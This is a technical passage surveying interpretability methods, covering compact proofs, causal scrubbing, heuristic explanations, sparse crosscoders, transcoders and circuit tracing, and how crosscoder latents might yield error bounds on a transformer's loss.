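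A bound on average accuracy does not exclude rare failures either. The cubic proof's 95.3% bound leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncovered. However, the program establishes which groups of sequences the model gets right, so one can derive a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs, including one chosen by an adversary.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses sampling to test the explanation itself. The experimenter replaces some of the model's activations with activations from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. If the model then performs much worse, the explanation has left out something important. In the example with ten components, the experimenter would take each component's contribution from a different random input and find that the answer is almost always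 right.

Gross and colleagues call their proofs "pessimal ablation" to contrast them with causal scrubbing. A compact proof gives the unexplained parts their most harmful values, while causal scrubbing gives them typical ones. Causal scrubbing therefore tolerates harmless noise and works on models far too large for existing proofs. However, its random replacement breaks up any coordination between the parts. If all ten components subtract together on certain rare inputs, the real model fails on those inputs and the scrubbed model does not, but the difference hardly affects the average.

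The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the max-of-K study, is looking for something between a proof and a test. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification by using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones. A heuristic explanation leads to an estimate rather than a guarantee. Quantities are assumed to be independent except where the explanation shows otherwise. The ten components, for example, would be treated like separate coin flips unless there were a specific reason to expect them to coincide.

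Estimates need a different standard of quality from proofs, because an estimate can't be unsound in the way a false proof can. Surprise accounting measures quality in bits, adding the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains after accepting it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, each correct answer has a probability of one half, so the total surprise is 1,000 bits. An explanation that has 100 bits of surprise and raises the probability of each correct answer to 99% leaves about 15 bits, for a total of about 115. The surprise of the explanation corresponds roughly to a proof's length, and the remaining surprise to the tightness of its bound. Unlike with proofs, noise that behaves as chance would predict doesn't ruin the score.

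The max-of-K study includes a small test of the independence assumption. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four noise matrices with random values and recomputed the largest shift in attention. It averaged 1.31, compared with 1.85 in the real model. The worst-case limit that took the least compute was 2,732, almost 1,500 times too high. The random estimate was far more accurate, but still about four standard deviations too low. The noise had some structure, with larger errors for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that training left these errors in place because a larger maximum tends to be further from the second-largest number, so noise matters less there. A heuristic estimate has no guarantee, so it would have missed this structure without any warning.

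More recent work also scores explanations without considering worst cases. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by its faithfulness and complexity, using the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that allows the shortest overall description. Like Gross and colleagues, they treat understanding as a form of compression, but finding a short description does not prove anything about the model's accuracy.

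Besides noise, manual work is an obstacle to proofs about larger models. For all the proofs above, researchers had to work out the mechanism, then write a program and a soundness argument to match. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies this work as the main bottleneck, and a language model has far too many mechanisms for it to be practical. If a crosscoder could supply the features of all layers at once, one general argument might replace the many that researchers would otherwise have to write.

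## Crosscoders and other dictionaries that span layers

If you train a separate SAE on every layer, nothing links a latent at one layer to a latent at the next. In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a single dictionary for all layers in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They published the work as a preliminary note and asked readers to treat it like results presented at a lab meeting.

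### Features that outlast or outgrow a layer

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a feature can stay there long after a layer has computed it. In an example by Lindsey and colleagues, features 1 and 2 are present at five consecutive layers. The model combines them into feature 3, which is present at the last three of these layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 latents, five each for features 1 and 2 and three for feature 3. A diagram of how the latents cause one another would consist mostly of arrows from a feature to itself one layer later. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents, one for each feature.

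A feature can also be spread across several layers, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Layers next to each other add to the same residual stream, so they can act almost like two halves of one wider layer. A model with more layers than a computation has steps may well split a step between neighbouring layers. For example, the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 might each write half of a feature's strength to the stream. An SAE trained on the output of either MLP would then find at most half of the feature.

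### One strength, many decoder vectors

A crosscoder computes one vector of latents $u$ from the activations $a^\ell$ of all layers $\ell$, and then reconstructs each layer with its own decoder:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{enc}\,a^\ell + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell = W^\ell_{dec}\,u + b^\ell_{dec}.$$

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell - \hat a^\ell\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i u_i\sum_\ell \lVert W^\ell_{dec,i}\rVert_2,$$

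where $W^\ell_{dec,i}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. With only one layer, this is the loss of an ordinary SAE, except that the penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors instead of fixing it at 1.

A latent has the same strength $u_i$ at every layer, but its decoder vectors can differ in direction and length. The length at each layer, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present there compared with other layers. If a latent's norms over five layers are 0, 0.1, 1, 0.9 and 0.3, the feature appears at the third layer and fades by the fifth. The penalty pushes the norm towards zero wherever the latent does little to improve the reconstruction.

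Lindsey and colleagues penalise the sum of the norms of a latent's decoder vectors. They could instead have joined the vectors into one long vector and penalised its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. If a latent has a decoder norm of 1 at one layer, adding a norm of 0.1 at another increases the summed penalty by 10%, but the long vector's norm by only 0.5%. Summing therefore removes weak decoder vectors more aggressively, which helps to show where a feature is located. It also keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. Penalising the long vector's norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents.

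In a crosscoder for an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some disappeared abruptly, but many faded gradually and had substantial norms at most or all layers. We would expect gradual growth from cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it could also occur if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it.

A feature's decoder vectors also changed direction substantially across layers, even between layers where the feature remained strong, though they stayed much more similar than chance would predict. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues counted a feature as the same across layers only if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder instead matches features that are active on the same inputs. For the linear representation hypothesis, this drift means that a feature may have a different direction at each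 layer rather than one direction for the whole model.

Lindsey and colleagues traced part of this drift to the MLPs. They trained a crosscoder whose encoder read only the residual stream before an MLP, and whose decoders reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: features present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. The features in both had only weakly correlated directions in the two places. An MLP therefore seems to output many features with the same meaning but in a new direction.

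### The original comparison with SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues compared the 18-layer crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, because it could use one latent where the SAEs needed several copies. But each crosscoder latent reads from and writes to 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

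The crosscoder's advantage was clearest in the number of active latents across the whole model. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method. A feature that persists through all 18 layers adds 18 to the SAEs' total and 1 to the crosscoder's, even if both describe it equally well. The lower count is still useful to anyone who wants a short description of the model, but it doesn't mean that the crosscoder reconstructs the activations more accurately.

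Lindsey and colleagues also tried to reduce compute by restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed roughly linearly with the window's width, and no width stood out as the best compromise between loss and compute. They did not test interpretability systematically, but their impression was that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents.

### Features that the penalty invents

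Researchers found the best-documented defect when they used crosscoders to compare two models. The activations come from the same layer of a base model and its chat-tuned version, and each latent has one decoder vector per model. A latent whose decoder norm is close to zero for the base model looks like a feature that fine-tuning created. Lindsey and colleagues found between four and five thousand latents specific to each model in a million-latent crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, but they could not readily interpret most of them.

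*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the penalty can produce such latents even when both models have the feature. One cause is shrinkage, which also occurs in SAEs. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty lowers each contribution by 0.1. A feature that contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model is then reduced to 0.9 and 0, so it looks exclusive to the chat model.

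The other cause, which they call latent decoupling, arises because the penalty can be the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. Suppose both models contain a feature with strength $u$ and a decoder norm of 1. One shared latent adds $\lambda u(1 + 1) = 2\lambda u$ to the loss. Two latents, one for each model, add $\lambda u + \lambda u = 2\lambda u$. Training can therefore split a shared feature into two apparently model-specific ones. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

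To detect both problems, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations when scaled by the best possible factor. They applied this test to crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the 3,176 latents that looked chat-only under the standard penalty were not specific to the chat model.

Their remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed average number of latents per token. It ranks latents by their activation strength times the sum of their decoder norms. Training no longer pushes a latent's small contribution in one model toward zero, and splitting a shared feature counts as two active latents instead of one. In a BatchTopK crosscoder with the same average of 100 active latents, the chat-only latents showed almost no sign of either problem.

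Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents ranked as more chat-specific by decoder norm reduced the difference by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. With the standard penalty, the same ranking did not help identify which latents reduced the difference most. Using all latents reduced the difference by 78% for both crosscoders, so BatchTopK gave cleaner latents without capturing more of the difference. Over full responses, the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the latents did.

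The decoupling problem has a counterpart across layers. For a feature with a norm of 1 at all 18 layers, the original penalty is $18\lambda u$ whether one latent or 18 separate latents represent it, so only the limited size of the dictionary encourages merging. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, which favours the merged version because it uses one instead of 18. This is a reason to prefer BatchTopK for layers too, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses it.

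Crosscoders can also compare one model at different stages of training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through 32 snapshots of Pythia models and found that most began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000.

### Do crosscoder latents really span layers?

The latents of a BatchTopK crosscoder can still depend mostly on one layer. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained BatchTopK crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. Judged by decoder norms, the latents were spread almost evenly over the layers. Demou and colleagues then set the input from one layer at a time to zero and recorded how much each latent's strength changed. They divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest one, which gives 1 if a latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them.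 The average was about 2, close to the 1.9 that a latent would score if its strength changed by 80% for one layer and by 10% for each of the others.

They treat this as a failure to learn cross-layer features, but a crosscoder that has learned such features can also score low. If a feature persists through eight layers, the encoder can detect it in the layer where it is clearest and ignore the other seven. The score reflects which layers the encoder reads, while the decoder norms show which layers the latent helps reconstruct, and these may differ.

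Their other measurements are harder to dismiss. The table shows the share of activation variance each method explained and how well its latents picked out the right texts in six classification tasks, such as identifying a programming language. The F1 score combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Variance explained: SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder | F1 score: SAEs | Crosscoder | fmxcoder |
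|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.6% | 87.0% | 93.3% | 65.7 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 99.2% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 65.0 | 47.4 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97.8% | 96.9% | 97.7% | 64.6 | 47.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 78.1% | 86.1% | 64.8 | 51.2 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder reconstructed worse than the SAEs in all four models. This need not contradict the 2024 result, which favoured crosscoders when both methods had the same total number of latents. If each SAE had the same settings as the crosscoder, with 64 active latents per token, the eight SAEs together could use 512.

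Demou and colleagues propose an improvement called the fmxcoder. It builds the encoder and decoder vectors of all latents from a shared set of smaller components, so that learning about one layer also affects the others. During training, it also hides each layer's activations from the encoder with a probability of 5%, which penalises latents that rely on one layer. Together, these changes roughly doubled the average dependence score.

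Reading from more layers probably did not make the latents better, though. Without the hiding step, the dependence score stayed near 2, yet the F1 scores were even higher, at 74 to 82, and the reconstruction was slightly better. The common components seem to account for most of the gain. These figures come from single training runs on eight layers, so they are weak evidence about crosscoders that cover a whole model.

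### Causal crosscoders and transcoders

All the crosscoders above are acausal except the one whose encoder read only the stream before an MLP. An acausal crosscoder reconstructs the same layers it reads from. It can show which features are present at each layer, but not how the model computes them, because the strength it assigns to a feature at layer 3 may depend on what its encoder reads at layer 15, which the model computes later.

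Barez and colleagues define a causal crosscoder as one that reads no layers later than the one it reconstructs, so information flows only forwards, as it does in the model. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It needed slightly less training compute than the acausal crosscoder to reach the same loss, but its dictionary had to be three to four times as large. Stricter versions predict only what later parts of the model will compute.

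The simplest strictly causal dictionary is a transcoder, which reads the input of one MLP and predicts its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes it as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for the MLP. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature affects another. With SAEs, the real MLP lies between the latents of two neighbouring layers, and its ReLUs make the effect of one latent depend on which others are active. A transcoder replaces those ReLUs with its own latents. Latent $i$ then adds

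$$u_i\,(w_{dec,i} \cdot w_{enc,j})$$

to the input of a later latent $j$ at the same position, if we ignore attention and normalisation. The dot product depends only on the weights. If it is 0.3, a strength of 2 always adds 0.6, whatever else is in the text.

### Replacement models and error nodes

A cross-layer transcoder combines this with the idea of a crosscoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ as

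$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,u^{\ell'},$$

where $u^{\ell'}$ contains the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. If several MLPs build up a feature together, one latent can represent their combined work.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of 11.5% with 88 active latents per token, and the largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7% with 235. They then replaced all MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions and kept the attention blocks. On prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, this replacement model predicted the same token half the time.

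Errors build up from layer to layer in a full replacement. For vision transformers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing only late MLPs kept performance close to the original, while replacing MLPs at all layers and positions lowered it. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders behaved very similarly in that study, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer ones better on all their measures.

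To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. It fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at the original model's values for that prompt, and adds the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. These steps guarantee that its activations and output match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain anything.

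The added differences appear as error nodes in a graph of the latents' effects on one another and on the output. An error node affects later latents but has no inputs, because nothing in the explanation accounts for it. The share of influence that comes from error nodes measures how much the explanation leaves out. In one example, with a cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost all nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

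Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also omits why the model attends to particular words. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing latents and comparing the effects in the local replacement model with those in the original model. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

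### Skipped steps

Merging layers shortens the explanation, sometimes by leaving out steps that the model performs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents at layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other, which the shorter graph left out.

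*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a model with hand-set weights. The model takes four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP makes the two comparisons, and a neuron in the second MLP fires only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all 16 cases without using any second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the real model, removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer.

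This differs from cross-layer superposition, in which several layers contribute to the same feature and one latent is the right description. Here the second layer uses a result that the first computed, so there are two separate steps. A training loss that rewards only accurate outputs and few active latents does not distinguish the two cases.

The penalty can even favour the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues base it on the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one, which Lindsey and colleagues had decided against for crosscoders. If a latent has one decoder vector of length 1, adding another of length 1 raises the joint length by only 0.41, to 1.41, while a separate latent for the second layer would add 1. Summing the individual lengths would remove this advantage, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed over the layers,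 so the advantage may not be the main cause.

Signs of the same shortcut appear in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. With a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the measured contributions to the top prediction came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contributions grew steadily with depth. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models. A proof about the original model cannot rely on such a replacement and has to follow the decoded activations through the model's own layers.

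## How a crosscoder can be turned into a proof

Gross and Agrawal outlined a proof of this kind in early 2025, a few months after the first crosscoders, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* derived it in more detail in June 2026. Nobody has completed such a proof for a whole model. The 2026 derivation gives explicit formulas only for MLP layers, and the researchers expect that their current procedure would give a vacuous bound for a full network.

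The proof compares two sequences of activations. In the model, layer $\ell$ applies a function $f^\ell$ to the activation $a^{\ell-1}$ to produce $a^\ell$, starting from the embedding $a^0$ and ending with $a^N$. The crosscoder decodes one vector of latents $u$ into an activation for every layer, $\hat a^\ell = W^\ell_{dec}u$. The researchers set the decoder biases to zero to avoid assigning them to any feature. If the decoded activations provably stay close to the real ones, one can calculate the loss from the decoded activations and add a margin for the difference. To keep the derivation simple, the researchers first treat each token position separately.

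### Storing the latents

The proof contains the latents $u$ for every token in the dataset. In the main crosscoder of the 2026 paper, about 20 of 1,536 latents are active per token. Listing which 20 takes about 150 bits, and storing their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 320. Storing the activations it reconstructs instead, at 17 places in the model, would take about 209,000 bits per token.

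Checking the proof does not involve the encoder. Every inequality below holds for any vector $u$, wherever it came from, so a badly chosen $u$ only weakens the bound. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Proof length counts only the checking, so training the crosscoder and encoding the dataset add nothing to it.

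For this reason, Gross and Agrawal conclude that a proof doesn't need causal crosscoders. An acausal encoder may assign strengths that depend on later layers, but the proof uses them only as guesses to test against the model's layers.

This way of counting leaves out a lot of computation. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told the podcast host Filan that encoding the dataset means running every data point through the model and recording all the activations. Anyone who has done this could also have recorded the exact loss, so the proof doesn't reduce the computation needed to find out how well a model performs on a fixed dataset. Its purpose is to measure how much of that performance the crosscoder explains.

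### Reading the loss from the last layer

In the simplified derivation, the loss is the distance between the last activation and a target vector $y$. By the triangle inequality, a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, so

$$\lVert a^N-y\rVert \;\leq\; \lVert \hat a^N-y\rVert + \lVert a^N-\hat a^N\rVert.$$

The distance from $\hat a^N$ to $y$ is the crosscoder's implied loss. One can compute it by decoding the stored latents directly to the last layer. The rest of the proof puts an upper bound on the gap between $a^N$ and $\hat a^N$.

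A language model's loss is a negative log probability, so a real proof must also turn the gap into a bound on the loss. If the gap changes no token's score by more than $s$, it raises the loss by at most $2s$, because the worst case lowers the correct token's score by $s$ and raises all the others by $s$. With unembedding vectors of length at most 1, a gap of 0.1 changes each score by at most 0.1, so it adds at most 0.2 to the loss.

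### Carrying the error upward

We can measure the gap directly at the embedding, because the embedding is a lookup table. For each token, we look up $a^0$, decode $u$ to get $\hat a^0$, and compute the distance between them. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest distance in the dataset.

For later layers, nobody can measure the gap without running the model. Suppose we already know that it is at most $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ at layer $\ell-1$. Passing the decoded activation through the real layer gives a useful point in between, $f^\ell(\hat a^{\ell-1})$, and the triangle inequality gives

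$$\lVert a^\ell-\hat a^\ell\rVert \;\leq\; \lVert f^\ell(a^{\ell-1})-f^\ell(\hat a^{\ell-1})\rVert \;+\; \lVert f^\ell(\hat a^{\ell-1})-\hat a^\ell\rVert.$$

The feature transition error at layer $\ell$ is the distance between $f^\ell(\hat a^{\ell-1})$ and $\hat a^\ell$, and $\delta_\ell$ is an upper bound on it. The first is the model's output at layer $\ell$ when its input is the latents decoded at layer $\ell-1$, and the second is the same latents decoded directly at layer $\ell$.

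The other distance depends on how much the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, define a function's Lipschitz constant as the smallest $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(p)-f(q)\rVert \leq K\,\lVert p-q\rVert \quad\text{for all inputs } p \text{ and } q.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. When one function follows another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. A layer that adds its block's output to the residual stream has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the block. For example, if the largest singular values of an MLP's $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ are 2 and 1, then the layer's constant $K$ is at most $1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$.

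Together these give the recursion

$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\delta_\ell.$$

Suppose the initial gap and every transition error are 0.1. The limits then grow as follows.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with $K = 3$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| Limit with $K = 1$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With $K = 3$, the initial gap accounts for 8.1 of the final 12.1. The transition errors of the four layers contribute 2.7, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so an error at the first layer adds 27 times as much to the final gap as the same error at the fourth. A gap of 12.1 could add up to 24.2 to the loss if the unembedding vectors have length 1. By comparison, a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a total loss of 10.8. TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the main model in the 2026 paper, has four attention blocks and four MLPs,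 so it needs at least eight steps. With $K = 3$, the limit on the gap after eight steps is 984.

Gross and Agrawal suggested training the crosscoder on more places inside each layer, so that each step covers less computation. Smaller steps can make $\delta$ easier to limit, but the growth remains because the recursion still multiplies the constants of all the steps.

Multiplying constants in this way can produce absurdly large limits for real transformers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the weight matrices small throughout training to see how low a whole transformer's constant could go. A 145-million-parameter model with a limit below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the restriction enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the limit rose to $10^{264}$.

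Despite this enormous limit, the restricted model's activations stayed small in practice. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, while the ordinary model's was 148,480. A Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, including many that never occur. The proof needs only a constant that holds within a distance $\varepsilon_{\ell-1}$ of the decoded activations, and this local constant can be much smaller. But the region it must cover grows with $\varepsilon$, so the advantage shrinks.

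### Attention needs bounded inputs

Kim and colleagues proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose three positions have single numbers as activations, 0, $R$ and $-R$, and the attention score of two positions is the product of their numbers. The position at 0 gives each position a score of 0, so it attends equally to all three and outputs their average, which is 0. If its own number rises slightly above 0, its attention moves towards $R$ and away from $-R$, and its output changes $2R^2/3 + 1/3$ times as fast as its input. This ratio is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$, and it grows without limit as $R$ increases.

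The proof must therefore restrict the size of attention's inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes dot-product attention as Lipschitz within a bounded region but not in general. Most transformers normalise the activations before each attention block, and Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that this keeps them within a radius $R$ that depends only on the normalisation's parameters. For a head that reads only the current and earlier positions, as in models that generate text, they prove

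$$K \leq \sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1)+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the value matrix, and $A$ combines the query and key matrices.

This limit is finite but can be very large. If both matrix norms are 1, for example, it is about 25 for 100 tokens and $R = 1$, and about 8,000 for $R = 21.5$, roughly the average size of attention inputs that Castin and colleagues measured in one version of BERT. The worst case grows with the square root of the text's length. On real text, the constants they measured in BERT grew more slowly, at about the fourth root, but in a trained GPT-2 they could grow faster than the square root, apparently because the inputs became larger in longer texts.

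### Splitting the transition error

Even with a small $K$, the proof needs $\delta_\ell$. The direct way to get it is to pass every token's decoded activation through the real layer, but this takes as much computation as running the model, so the proof would be no shorter than brute force.

The alternative is to study the latents one at a time. For each latent $v$, one chooses a function $g^\ell_v(u_v)$ that describes its usual contribution to layer $\ell$ when its strength is $u_v$. This function may not depend on the other latents or on the context, and it must be zero when the latent is inactive. Adding and subtracting these contributions gives

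$$\lVert f^\ell(\hat a^{\ell-1})-\hat a^\ell\rVert \;\leq\; \underbrace{\Big\lVert f^\ell(\hat a^{\ell-1})-\sum_v g^\ell_v(u_v)\Big\rVert}_{\text{interaction part}}+\underbrace{\sum_v\big\lVert g^\ell_v(u_v)-u_vW^\ell_{dec,v}\big\rVert}_{\text{single-feature part}}.$$

The single-feature part compares what a latent does on its own with its decoder vector at the next layer. Suppose a latent with strength $u$ makes a neuron output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2u-0.5)$, while the decoder gives $1.5u$. They agree at strength 1, but at 0.5 the neuron outputs 0.5 and the decoder gives 0.75, and at 0.2 they give 0 and 0.3. A latent has the same strength at every layer, so this part vanishes only if the layer's response is proportional to that strength. Each error depends on one number, so the proof can handle this part with little compute. One can work out a table of errors for each latent in advance and then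 look up the stored strengths.

The interaction part measures how much the output of latents active together differs from the sum of their separate outputs. Suppose one latent adds 2 to a neuron's input, another subtracts 1, and there is no bias. Separately they produce outputs of 2 and 0, which sum to 2, but together they produce 1, so the interaction error is 1. If the decoder gives 1.8 for the positive latent and 0 for the negative one, the single-feature part is 0.2. The bound on the transition error is then 1.2, although the actual error is $|1 - 1.8| = 0.8$. The bound is larger because the two parts have opposite signs and partly cancel, while the triangle inequality adds their sizes.

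This is where the linear interaction assumption comes in. In the notation of the proof, the assumption is that

$$f^\ell\Big(\sum_v u_vW^{\ell-1}_{dec,v}\Big)\approx\sum_v g^\ell_v(u_v).$$

Storing the latents, reading off the loss and carrying errors upward all work without the assumption. If it held exactly, the interaction part would be zero, and studying each latent separately would be enough. Gross and Agrawal call the assumption "somewhat unrealistic" and expect many violations, so the proof must include a bound on how badly it fails. The general derivation assumes that an efficiently computable bound exists and leaves finding it to a separate analysis of each type of layer.

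Gross proposed looking for this limit in pairs of latents. Filan asked why interactions among three or five latents would not matter, and Gross replied that they could, and that the size of the groups is a choice. Larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. If 100 latents are active and the proof doesn't compare them at all, then for each latent it has to treat the other 99 as if they were at full strength. Comparing pairs is enough to identify the strongest latent at a neuron and determine how much each of the others contributes relative to it. If three latents interact strongly in one place, the proof can use triples there and pairs elsewhere.

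### A letter from another position

Gross and Agrawal illustrate the difference between reconstructing activations and explaining them with the prompt "The first letter of January is", which the model should continue with "J". An attention head at the last position, "is", has to find "January", extract its first letter and bring it to that position. Before this step, nothing in the stream at "is" predicts the letter.

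Suppose a crosscoder has a latent for "the next token is J" that is active at "is" with strength 5. Its decoder norm is 0 before the attention layer and 1 after it, so the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations both before and after the layer exactly. But if the proof treats each position separately, as in the simplified derivation, the layer receives only the decoded activation at "is" and cannot produce the J. The transition error at this position is then about 5.

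Including all positions in the layer's input removes this error. Let $r_{\ell-1}$ and $r_\ell$ be the true reconstruction errors before and after the layer. Since the real layer turns the real activations at $\ell-1$ into the real ones at $\ell$, the transition error is at most

$$K_\ell\,r_{\ell-1}+r_\ell,$$

which is zero if the reconstruction is perfect everywhere. The proof can't take advantage of this, because checking the reconstruction errors would mean running the model.

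The proof has to build its bound from the contributions of individual latents, so it can't capture what latents produce only in combination. For example, a latent for "January" at one position and a latent for "first letter" at another produce the output "J" only together. If the prompt asked for the last letter, the same "January" latent would have to lead to a "y". No function of one latent's strength can describe both cases, so the missing "J" becomes part of the interaction error. A crosscoder can therefore leave a computation unexplained even when it has no reconstruction error.

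### Counting the cost

Checking every pair of 1,536 latents takes about 2.4 million forward passes, since the number of passes grows with the square of the number of latents. A complete proof might need more than one pass per pair, because an interaction also depends on how strongly each latent is active. The researchers trained their crosscoder on 2.1 million stories, so by this count the proof seems to save no computation compared with running the model on all of them.

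However, a pass for a pair covers only one position, while a pass for a story covers every token in the story. If stories average 200 tokens, brute force has to process 420 million positions, about 178 times the number of pairs.

The proof also requires some computation for every token, and for a small model this matters more than the pairs. In a model with four layers and 768 dimensions, the layers' weight matrices take about 28 million multiplications per token. Turning the final activation into scores for 50,000 possible tokens takes another 38 million. The crosscoder proof skips the layers but still needs the scores, so it saves less than half of these multiplications. Gross and Agrawal suggest training the crosscoder on the scores as well, so that the proof can decode them directly from the latents. With 20 active latents, this takes about one million multiplications per token.

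The table applies these figures to the 420 million tokens. It leaves out smaller costs, such as the calculation of attention scores.

| Method | Work per token | Work for pairs | Total compared with brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 67 million | none | 100% |
| 1,536 latents, usual unembedding | 38 million | 2.4 million passes | 58% |
| 1,536 latents, scores decoded directly | 1 million | 2.4 million passes | 1.7% |
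| 1 million latents, scores decoded directly | 1 million | 1 trillion passes | about 1,000 times as much |

With a million latents, checking pairs takes most of the computation. That work does not grow with the dataset, so a crosscoder of any fixed size gives a proof shorter than brute force once the dataset is large enough. For this small model with a million latents, the dataset would need about 430 billion tokens. Checking triples would take far more work, since even 1,536 latents have 3.6 billion combinations.

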